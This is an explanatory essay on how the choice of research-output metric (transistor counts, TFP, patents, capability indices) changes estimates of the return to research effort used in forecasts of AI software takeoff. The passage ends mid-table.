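# How the choice of research output metric drives estimates of returns to AI software progress

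## What research productivity means and why takeoff forecasts need it

Research productivity is the proportional improvement in a technology per unit of research effort. Economists developed the idea to study the sources of economic growth. AI forecasters have since borrowed the theory around it to ask whether AI progress would speed up, hold steady or slow down if AI systems took over AI research. In the standard model, the answer depends on the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research put into it doubles. Progress under automated research accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

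Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, although they describe much the same decade of progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put it at about 1.4 for computer vision between 2012 and 2022, and about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate it at roughly 1 for AI as a whole. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for hardware that has stopped growing.

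Some of this spread is noise. The 90% interval on the computer vision estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so that study does not settle which side of the line vision is on. But much of the disagreement comes from differences in what analysts counted as output. Software quality has no natural unit, so analysts must choose something measurable to stand for it before they can say that it doubled.

### Software, hardware and takeoff

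AI systems improve when developers use more or better chips and when they write better software. Software here includes a model's training algorithms, network design, training data and fine-tuning. It also includes scaffolding, the code around the finished model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps.

Forethought divides software progress into efficiency improvements, where a new system does roughly what an older one did with less computing power, and capability improvements, where it does things the older one could not. Efficiency improvements are much easier to count. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation and giving it a simple interface, but there is no agreed way to measure how many times this doubled the system's quality.

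A takeoff forecast predicts whether AI progress will accelerate once AI systems do most or all of the research that improves them, how long the acceleration will last, and how far capabilities will advance before something stops them. Forecasters pay special attention to software because its feedback loop is fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

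A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating through software improvements alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. Researchers use the shorter term "intelligence explosion" in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. They call the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

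### The Jones equation

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe the growth of productivity across a whole economy. Later authors applied it to single technologies, including computer hardware, crops and medicines. In the notation common in work on AI, it is:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as how much useful work an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing. Its growth rate is measured relative to its current level, so a rise from 100 to 103 in a year is 3% growth. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The other three symbols are constants that analysts try to estimate from data.

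λ (lambda) governs how strongly the pace of progress responds to research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

β (beta) governs how quickly further improvement gets harder as the technology advances. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate that a given research staff can achieve by 2^(−β), so with β at 1 the same people manage half the growth rate they managed before. The customary name for this, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also uses, is the fishing-out effect. At β = 0 ideas get no harder to find, and a constant staff could deliver steady exponential growth for ever.

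θ (theta) is a scaling constant. It affects how fast everything happens, but has no bearing on whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The return to research effort is the ratio r = λ/β. It is high when extra researchers help a lot and ideas run out slowly. (Ord uses the letter r for a different expression, 1 + λ − β. His r and the ratio always lie on the same side of 1, but their values differ.)

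Separate estimates of λ and β need data that rarely exist, because output and research effort tend to climb together and a statistician cannot easily tell which of the two constants is at work. The ratio is easier to get. Suppose A has been growing at a steady rate. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. Yet both of its moving parts are changing. A is rising, which pulls A^(−β) down at β times the growth rate of A. E is rising as well, which pushes E^λ up at λ times the growth rate of E. The product stays constant only if the two movements cancel:

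β × growth of A = λ × growth of E

Dividing both sides by β and by the growth of E gives

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of E

This agrees with the definition of r in terms of doublings. When research effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, so the ratio also equals the number of times output doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues got their figure of 1 directly from this formula. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, was tripling every year, and that research effort, a blend of staff and computing, was too. Such calculations normally measure growth in log points, the change in the natural logarithm. A tripling is about 1.10 log points, and 1.10 divided by 1.10 is 1.

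Their paper also lists other published growth rates for algorithmic efficiency. One estimate is a tenfold gain each year across the entire process of building a model, including the later stages of training. Another covers only pretraining, the long initial stage of training, and is a 2.5-fold gain each year for models at the largest scale and a 1.5-fold gain for small ones. With research effort still tripling every year, the tenfold rate gives an r of about 2.1, the 2.5-fold rate about 0.8 and the 1.5-fold rate about 0.4. The research input is the same in each case, so changing what counts as output is enough to move r from well above the threshold to well below it.

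The formula is exact only when growth is steady. Stockfish improved unevenly, with a large jump in 2020 when it adopted a neural network. Simple division gives an r of 2.4 for Stockfish, while Erdil and colleagues estimate 0.8 by fitting the full equation to the same data.

### What automation changes

Up to this point E has been something that people decide on, mostly by hiring. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of the research, on a fixed stock of hardware, and let A measure how efficiently they run. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles with it. In symbols, E = cA, where c stands for the amount of hardware. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

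growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (cA)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

θ and c^λ do not change, so the exponent λ − β decides what happens. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate climbs as A climbs. If λ equals β, A drops out and growth is steady. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows as the technology improves. Since λ exceeds β exactly when λ/β exceeds 1, the condition for acceleration is r above 1.

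Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through this case and borrows the labels "foom" and "fizzle" for acceleration and slowdown. It cautions that the derivation treats thinking as the only input, although research may also need scarce computing power for experiments. The derivation also requires research effort to rise in proportion to A, which fits a measure of running efficiency better than a measure of training efficiency. Finally, it assumes full automation. For the partly automated research of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

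Forethought illustrates the mechanism with a toy model. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same hardware then runs two AI researchers, four after the next doubling, and so on. The cases differ in how many papers each further doubling takes.

| | Slowing | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
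| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| β, if λ is 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| r | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

In the slowing case, each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, but the workforce only doubles, so the doubling takes 1.5 times as long. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much work and the workforce still doubles, so the doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

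Those shrinking intervals add up to eight months, by which time the toy model has gone through infinitely many doublings. We should not expect this of a real system. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears computational and physical limits, though we don't know how far off those limits are. Ord adds that infinite growth would require the time one generation of AI takes to build the next to shrink towards zero. If each generation takes at least some minimum time to build, growth can still outpace any exponential, but it cannot become infinite. An r above 1 therefore supports a forecast of acceleration for some period, but estimating the length of that period requires other evidence.

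A forecaster who knows r exactly can still be badly wrong about dates, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, and r is only their ratio. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Halving both constants leaves r at 1.39, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the previous one, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months.

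Software can also improve rapidly for a year when r is below 1. Forethought projects a case with r at 0.7 in which the first doubling under full automation takes one month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Falling research productivity and slowing progress

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors documented that researchers in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have had to put in more and more effort to sustain the same rate of progress. This fall in research productivity does not imply that automated AI research would slow down, because research productivity can fall without r being below 1.

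Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by E. When λ is 1, this equals θ · A^(−β), which falls as A rises whenever β is above 0. Under full automation, however, progress slows only if β is greater than λ. If β is between 0 and λ, each researcher achieves less over time, but overall progress accelerates because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

The accelerating case in the table lies in that range. A paper there represents one month of one AI researcher's work. The first doubling takes two researcher-months, the next takes three and the one after that takes 4.5, so research productivity falls by a third with each doubling, while the pace of progress rises by a third. Chan and colleagues' averages are nearly the same, with research productivity dropping by about a third and the growth rate rising by 31% with each doubling.

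Whether progress slows depends on the research workforce. With a constant staff of human researchers, any β above 0 slows progress. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the historical studies of AI software, including those by Erdil and colleagues and by Forethought, as showing that in this case software growth would not sustain itself without some further feedback. The same studies estimate r above 1 for several kinds of software. The two findings are compatible because the number of researchers is constant in the first and rises with A in the second.

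In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that fully automating research is not enough to cause one. If β exceeds λ, each generation of machines still builds a better successor, but takes longer to do so than the previous generation did.

Computer hardware has had both falling research productivity and a high r. Sustaining its progress took ever more research effort, yet Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, which is an r of about 7. Forethought cites this estimate but warns that it may be somewhat too high. Hardware did not see runaway progress because cheaper chips did not supply a proportional increase in chip designers.

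## How economists have measured the output of research

The evidence that research productivity falls over time comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which covers computer chips, crops, medicines, companies and the US economy as a whole.

### Growth as the measure of ideas

The study starts from an identity:

growth rate of output = research productivity × number of researchers

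*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay that disputes the study's conclusion, explains that the same equation applies to crop yields, chip density or the productivity of a whole economy. The equation is true by definition. Bloom and his co-authors tested the further claim that research productivity stays constant. Many models of economic growth make this assumption, which is equivalent to setting β to 0.

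Ideas have no obvious unit, so *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines one idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage. Growth of 2% in a year then counts as the same number of ideas whether the technology is primitive or advanced. The paper acknowledges that this is a convenient definition, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

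The working-paper version of the study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double, its effective number of researchers stays the same. An OECD chapter on the subject notes that this is not a headcount, because some of the money goes to equipment and materials.

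The authors also set λ to 1. Research productivity then falls at β times the growth rate of output, which gives a quick way to calculate β:

β = rate of decline of research productivity ÷ growth rate of output

The return to research effort, r, is then 1/β.

### Chips, crops and medicines

For computer chips, the output is the number of transistors on a processor. Under Moore's law, this number doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year in log points. Bloom and colleagues assume that this rate held steady from 1971 to 2014. Their input, R&D at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, rose 18-fold. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, and so an r of about 5.

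In a January 2017 draft of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 78-fold, compared with 18-fold in the later version. Both versions used the same output, so the revision came entirely from the input. The draft left out chip research at large companies such as IBM and AT&T, but the researchers wrote that they were using patent data to estimate how much of these companies' R&D went into semiconductors. By September they had added these estimates. Companies like IBM were already doing a lot of chip research in 1971, so including them raised the starting level and reduced the measured growth. Intel's share of the estimated total for 1971 dropped from 2.7% to 0.4%. This is probably why the estimate fell from 78 to 18. The draft's figures imply an r of about 3.5 for chips, and r is far above the threshold of 1 in both versions.

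The published article, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, also measures the semiconductor industry's research output by productivity growth instead of transistor counts. On this measure, research productivity fell between 5-fold and 13-fold from 1975 to 2011, depending on whose R&D is included, according to Bui's (2025) slides on the article.

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the output is the harvest per acre planted. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at about 1.5% a year. They also depend on weather, pests and what farmers put on their fields, so the series is smoothed and growth is measured over five-year periods. The input is public and private R&D on each crop. Effective spending on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and research productivity fell 52-fold. When research on pesticides and herbicides is included, spending rose about 5-fold and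 research productivity fell 12-fold. For cotton, research productivity under this wider definition rises by 1.3% a year instead of falling.

According to Bui, the authors chose harvest per acre over harvest per farmer because it depends more closely on the seed research whose cost they could measure. Tractors and satellite navigation raise the harvest per farmer, but the R&D series includes none of the spending on them. When output improves for reasons outside the measured input, research looks more productive than it is.

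Research output was harder to measure in medicine. One measure is the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Research effort at drug companies rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, for a 5-fold fall overall. Bloom and colleagues doubt that counting approvals is a good measure, because it gives every drug the same weight when only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes.

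They therefore also measure the years of life that medical progress saves. For a given disease, this is the product of the share of deaths it causes, the average years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in its death rate. They found no good data series on research spending by disease, so they measure research input by counting either all scientific publications or only those that report clinical trials. For all cancers together, trial publications rose 14-fold between 1975 and 2006, and research productivity based on them fell by a factor of almost 5. With all publications as the input, it fell by a factor of only 1.2.

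Research productivity in cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. At the peak, each trial publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one by 2006. The authors suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder. They give no β for any of the medical cases, because life expectancy grows by a roughly constant number of years per decade instead of a constant percentage. Without a β, r can't be calculated and compared with the threshold.

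### Four outputs for the same kind of firm

Case studies may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded US companies. They measured input as each company's R&D spending, again deflated by wages. For output they tried sales revenue, stock-market value, employment, or sales per employee. They reason that a company with better ideas grows, because its market value jumps on news of a patent and companies with more patents later tend to gain sales and staff. They accept that sales and employment also change for reasons unrelated to research.

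The table sets their results for firms observed across three decades beside some of the other cases. The last column is 1/β.

| Case | Output | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r, if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per processor | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only | Harvest per acre | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | Harvest per acre | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
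| Listed firms | Stock-market value | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms | Sales revenue | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms | Sales per employee | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms | Employment | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Research productivity falls in every row, but r for listed firms is above 1 if output is measured by stock-market value and well below 1 if it is measured by employment. The samples differ somewhat, ranging from 319 to 469 firms, and β is rounded to one decimal place, so little can be concluded from the difference between 0.9 and 1.1. The gap between the estimates for stock-market value and employment is larger.

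The paper excludes any decade in which a firm's output fell, on the grounds that a decline is not the result of innovation. Excluding these declines could bias the results, so the paper repeats the sales calculation with those firms included and every growth rate below 1% raised to 1%. Research productivity over three decades then falls about 8-fold, compared with 9-fold in the main calculation.

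### Total factor productivity

For the economy as a whole, economists usually take total factor productivity (TFP) as the output of research. TFP is the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital cannot explain. To calculate its growth, they subtract the contribution of each input from the growth of the economy:

TFP growth = output growth − labour share × labour growth − capital share × capital growth

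The shares are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3%, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and that labour receives two thirds of income. Labour then accounts for 0.67 percentage points of growth and capital for 1 percentage point, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3%.

Bloom and his co-authors found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth had declined somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. The working paper gives a β of 3.4 for the US economy. The published article gives 3.1, which Erdil and colleagues convert to an r of about 0.32. They also re-estimate r from the same data and get about 0.25.

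Researchers might exhaust one technology after another while the economy keeps growing through new ones, as electricity followed steam. This whole-economy figure includes that growth, which case studies of chips or corn would miss. Other economists had pointed out that if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product may have as many researchers as before, and research productivity for each product may be constant even as the whole-economy figure falls. The case studies were a response to this argument. Research productivity fell in both kinds of data, so neither the shift to new technologies nor the growing number of products accounts for the whole decline.

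TFP has serious weaknesses as a measure of ideas, though. Economists can't observe it directly. They calculate it as what remains after the subtraction, so it includes every error in the other terms and every source of growth they left out. If workers move from badly run firms to well run ones, TFP rises without any new ideas. Erdil and colleagues note that separating out this effect leaves less growth to attribute to ideas, which lowers r. TFP estimates also depend on how economists value education and measure the income of workers and owners.

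Economists can disagree even about how fast an economy has grown. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's annual TFP growth from 1978 onwards. One is 3.6%, and the other, which uses a different series for Chinese output, is about zero. Dividing each by the growth of Chinese research would give a positive r for the first and an r of about zero for the second.

Smaller choices about how to measure output also affect the estimates. In the January draft, US research productivity fell 48-fold. The authors then added back the growth that official statistics credit to R&D and other intellectual property, without changing the figures for research effort, and the fall shrank to 41-fold.

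### Objections and replies

Alexey Guzey, an independent researcher, published a critique of the study with several co-authors that objects, among other things, to its use of TFP. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, and Guzey argues that anyone who treats it as a measure of innovation must accept the absurd conclusion that American technology went backwards in those years. He is right that TFP can fall without a loss of knowledge. In a recession, for example, firms leave staff and machines idle, which lowers measured TFP. Bloom and his co-authors use averages over decades, which remove some but not all of this movement. Guzey's argument does not apply to their results for chips or crops, where the output is a physical quantity.

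His critique of those cases concerns the input, research effort. According to Erdil and colleagues, he and his co-authors argue that reasonable changes to how it is measured overturn the findings, above all for Moore's law. In the working paper, research productivity for chips falls on every measure, though the fall is 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure and about 350-fold if only Intel and its rival AMD count. For the whole economy, Erdil and colleagues side more with the critics, because they found only weak statistical evidence that measured research effort affects TFP at all.

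The published article contains a general defence, summarised by Bui, against the objection that output is mismeasured. In most of the cases, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could be constant only if the true growth rate of output doubled just as often. If TFP had been growing at 1.5% a year in 1950 and that rate had doubled every 13 years, it would have reached 48% a year by 2015, which no plausible error in the statistics could hide. The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find still stands if official figures miss the same amount of growth every year.

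This is a good defence of the claim that β is above 0, but a much weaker defence of the value of r. Between 1948 and 2014, measured TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 0.27. If measured TFP growth were too low by one percentage point a year, the true r would be 0.47. It would have to be too low by 3.7 points a year for r to reach 1, so the US economy very probably stays below that threshold. Estimates of r for AI software are often close to 1, so a much smaller error in measuring output would move r across the threshold.

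A further objection is about timing. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years but also loses value over time. Some research may therefore only replace knowledge that has stopped working, as when a pest overcomes a crop's resistance, and yield data would show no gain from it. A delay alone is less of a problem if research effort grows steadily, because a ten-year lag then changes the estimated level of research productivity but not its trend. A sudden acceleration in effort distorts the trend, because the new researchers are counted years before their results.

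*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the view that ideas are getting harder to find. It separates two steps that measures like TFP combine, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. It measures the first step by counting US firms' patents over more than four decades, and finds that patents per unit of R&D have increased on average. The estimated percentage rise in patents associated with a 1% rise in R&D has stayed flat or risen.

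In the second step, they compare each firm's growth in patents with its growth in output per worker. The two are about as closely related as they used to be. The decline in firms' growth has come from the part that patents do not account for. On this view, something other than the supply of ideas is holding growth back.

In the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort and her co-authors report little sign of a general decline in high-quality patenting. Their conclusion covers breakthrough patents and citations from outside the firm as well as simple counts. This is some evidence against a possible defense of Bloom, that firms now patent smaller inventions. Much of the disagreement is about what "idea" means. Bloom and his co-authors define an idea by the growth it produces, so slower growth per researcher means fewer ideas per researcher, while Fort and her co-authors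 define it by the patent. If each patent stood for the same percentage improvement in technology, a constant number of patents per researcher would mean a β of 0 and an r with no upper limit. With TFP as the output, r for the same economy is about 0.32.

### Counting patents and papers

Economists like to measure research output with patents because governments keep complete records of them, with dates, owners and technical fields. Erdil and colleagues list Porter and Stern (2000) and Lanjouw and Schankerman (2004) among the studies that do this. But a simple count gives a minor change to a bottle cap the same weight as the transistor. The count can also rise without an increase in invention, because firms file more patents when a government makes them easier to get or more valuable in court. Firms may also patent defensively, to keep rivals out of a market.

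Counts of scientific papers have similar problems. Universities reward publication, and a group that has made one discovery can often report it in several papers. The main problem is that the number of papers rises with the number of people writing them, whether or not they find anything important.

Estimates of productivity in cancer research depend heavily on whether publications are counted as input or output. Bloom and his co-authors use trial publications to measure effort, though they note that other studies use publications to measure output. Counting the trials as output would suggest that the field became 14 times as productive in three decades, whereas counting them as input implies that its research productivity fell almost 5-fold.

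If an analyst uses the total number of papers as both the output and the cumulative input, the two always double together, so r is exactly 1 whether the field is progressing rapidly or has stopped discovering anything. Comparing papers with researchers is a less obvious version of the same mistake. If each researcher publishes about the same number of papers every year, total papers grow in proportion to total researcher-years, and r again comes out at about 1.

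Some researchers have tried to weigh papers by their influence. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) scored papers and patents by how "disruptive" they were. A work scores high if later authors cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests it replaced what came before. They found the average score had fallen for decades in every major field, although the number of highly disruptive works held roughly steady. An average can fall because researchers publish many more ordinary papers, so it is a poor guide to total output.

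Critics have also questioned whether the decline is real. Vincent Holst and co-authors (2024) traced much of it to gaps in the databases. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score, and such gaps are more common in older records. Alexander Petersen and co-authors pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the score even if science has not changed.

### Code written by AI

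AI laboratories now publish their own counts. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its working software. This is useful evidence of how far the company has automated programming, but as evidence of faster software progress it has the same weaknesses as a count of papers.

An AI share of 80% can grow by only a quarter before it reaches 100%, while the efficiency of AI software could double many times. The share also leaves out how much code is produced. Suppose that people at a company write 200 changes a month and AI writes 800. The AI share would rise to 90% if AI wrote 1,800 changes and people still wrote 200, which would double the total. It would also rise to 90% if AI still wrote 800 and people wrote only 89, which would reduce the total.

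Measuring output by the total amount of merged code would not solve the problem. AI can easily write long programs, and much of a laboratory's code runs websites, billing and internal tools that do not improve its models. Even in research code, length is a poor measure of value. A one-line change to a training method might cut the cost of building a model by a tenth, while thousands of lines of testing software might not reduce it at all.

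Code is also part of the effort that goes into AI research. Engineers write it to run experiments, which may or may not lead to a better model. If AI doubles the amount of code and the models improve no faster than before, research productivity has halved. An analyst who counted the code as output would report that research had become twice as productive.

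## Why the result depends on the unit of output

Two analysts who agree on what researchers achieved can still get different values of r if they measure that progress in different units. Suppose one counts the transistors that fit on a square centimetre of chip, while the other counts those that fit side by side along one centimetre. Halving the length and width of each transistor multiplies the count per area by four and the count per length by two. The count per area therefore doubles twice each time the count per length doubles once, so it gives an r that is twice as high.

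### Powers of the same metric

The count per length is the square root of the count per area. More generally, suppose A follows the Jones equation and B = A^k measures the same progress, where k is any positive number. Since ln B = k ln A, B always grows k times as fast as A:

growth rate of B = kθ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is equal to B^(1/k), so A^(−β) is equal to B^(−β/k):

growth rate of B = kθ · B^(−β/k) · E^λ

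This is another Jones equation. λ is the same as before, but β has become β/k, so the return to research effort is

r measured with B = λ ÷ (β/k) = k × r measured with A

Suppose cumulative research effort doubles twice while A doubles three times, from 1 to 8. Then r is 1.5. If the output measure is the square root of A instead, it grows from 1 to 2.83, which is one and a half doublings, so r is 0.75. An analyst who compares r with 1 would forecast acceleration under full automation using A, but a slowdown using its square root. An analyst who measured output as A^k and chose k freely could get any positive value of r from this history.

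A change of unit doesn't affect the result if it multiplies every figure by the same constant. Converting a corn harvest from bushels to tonnes, for example, leaves the number of doublings the same and changes only θ.

Research productivity also falls at the same rate whether output is measured as A or B, because B's growth per researcher is k times A's in every year. The 18-fold fall for computer chips would be the same whether transistors are counted per area or per length. But if the count per area grows at 35% a year, the count per length grows at 17.5%, which raises β from about 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers r from about 5 to 2.5. Because β depends on the unit of output, it is hard to learn much by comparing it across fields that have no common unit, such as corn harvests (7.2) and transistor counts (0.2).

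### Logarithmic indices

Some scores, such as chess ratings, rise by a fixed number of points each time the quantity they measure is multiplied by a fixed factor. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points as that opponent, whether their ratings are 1,400 and 1,000 or 3,400 and 3,000. But the higher rating is 40% above the lower one in the first case and only 13% above it in the second.

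Such an index has the form

I = a + b ln A

where a sets the starting point of the scale and b sets how many points an improvement earns. If A grows steadily at the rate g from a starting level A₀, then after t years

I = a + b ln A₀ + bgt

The index I rises by bg points every year, so its proportional growth rate, bg/I, falls as I rises. An analyst who looks only at this growth rate would think progress was slowing down.

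Suppose an index starts at 100 and gains 10 points each time A doubles, and that A and cumulative research effort both double every year. If A is the measure of output, r is always 1. Over the first ten years the index rises from 100 to 200, which is one doubling for ten doublings of effort, so r is 0.10 if the index is the measure. Over the next ten years the index rises from 200 to 300, and r falls to 0.06. If the designers had started the scale at 1,000 instead of 100, r for the first ten years would have been 0.014.

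The index can even create diminishing returns where A has none. If β is 0 for A, a constant research staff makes A grow exponentially. The index then gains the same number of points every year, so its growth rate is inversely proportional to its level, as in the Jones equation with β equal to 1.

One remedy is to use the exponential of the index, e^I, as the metric. This equals e^a · A^b, a constant times a power of A, so the Jones equation applies again with k equal to b. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI fits to models' results on many benchmarks. Using Epoch's data, they put b at about 6.5 for training compute, so a 1% increase in compute raises e^I by about 6.5%. They assume that a gain in training efficiency has the same effect as an equal increase in compute. So r is about 6.5 times as large when output is measured by e^I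 as when it is measured by training compute efficiency. This factor still depends on the scale of the index, and would be about 3.25 if Epoch had given half as many points for each improvement.

### Additive growth in economics

Economists similarly disagree about whether to measure productivity growth in percentages. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) argues that TFP rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it rises by about 0.0245 a year. That is growth of about 2.5% at first, but half that rate once TFP has doubled, roughly 40 years later. On this view, US productivity growth appears to have slowed because economists compare linear growth with an exponential trend.

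Philippon tested this by fitting both models to US data from 1947 to 1983 and using them to forecast the years from 1984 to 2019. The additive model's straight line was much closer to the actual data. He also made rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 onwards, and the additive model did better in every country. He allows the size of the yearly step to change occasionally, as it did in the US around 1930, when electricity came into wide use.

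Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the comparison with Bayesian methods. They gave the additive model an initial probability of 10% and updated it according to how well each model forecast US TFP ten years ahead. By 2022 its probability was close to 100%. This is good evidence against a constant exponential trend, but they could not reject some models that curve upwards less sharply than an exponential.

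Measuring output in absolute amounts instead of percentages can reverse a finding about research productivity. The OECD chapter on the debate gives the example of US corn between 1980 and 2008. Agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from 100 to 150, so annual percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1%. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas got harder to find, but someone counting bushels would conclude that research was as productive as ever.

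If the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014, the number added each year grows about three-million-fold. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each researcher added more than 160,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the beginning. Measured by percentage growth instead, research productivity fell 18-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, another short comment on the study, asks why anyone should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes more researchers than the first doubling did.

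One reply is that discoveries in chipmaking often bring proportional gains. A new material that lets 5% more transistors fit on a chip adds 5 transistors to a chip with 100 and 50,000 to a chip with a million. It would be odd to call the same discovery 10,000 times as productive because it came later. Philippon himself thinks Moore's law is probably better than linear but worse than exponential.

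The unit also determines whether a trend is a straight line or a curve. TFP is normally a multiplier on the combined output of labour and capital, but economists can also write technology as a multiplier on labour alone. If capital receives 30% of income, the labour multiplier is TFP raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. When TFP follows a straight line, the labour multiplier curves upwards. An r of 0.32 measured with TFP would be 0.46 measured with the labour multiplier. Philippon considers both forms and finds that TFP with gains from education included is about as close to linear as the labour multiplier with those gains left out.

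Treating growth as additive also reduces the measured fall in research productivity less for the whole economy than for chips. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If TFP has risen by about the same absolute amount each year, the yearly gain per researcher has fallen about 23-fold, compared with the 41-fold fall that Bloom et al. found using percentage growth.

Philippon recognises that a growing number of researchers complicates his model, and suggests one way to reconcile it with that growth. In this account, knowledge accumulates in proportion to the amount of research, and productivity is the logarithm of knowledge. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, knowledge eventually does too, while productivity rises in a straight line. This could happen if researchers draw ideas at random from a suitable distribution and only the best idea so far matters. An economist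 who could observe knowledge directly would measure an r of 1, while one who observed only productivity would measure a much lower r that kept falling, as with the logarithmic index.

### What survives a change of unit

For a takeoff forecast, progress matters because it enlarges the AI research workforce. The derivation of the threshold assumed that research effort rises in proportion to A once AI systems do all of the research. To drop that assumption, let φ (phi) be the percentage growth in effective AI research labour from a 1% rise in the output metric, with hardware fixed. Effective labour takes quality into account, so one excellent AI researcher may count as several ordinary ones. Research effort is now

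E = cA^φ

and substituting this into the Jones equation gives

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (cA^φ)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(φλ−β)

Growth accelerates if φλ is greater than β. Dividing both by β gives the condition

φ × r > 1

Now measure the same progress with B = A^k. Research effort is c · B^(φ/k), so the conversion exponent becomes φ/k, while r becomes k times r. The two factors of k cancel and the product is unchanged. In the invented example, suppose that φ is 1 for A:

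| Output metric | Rise in the metric | r | φ | φ × r | r needed for acceleration |
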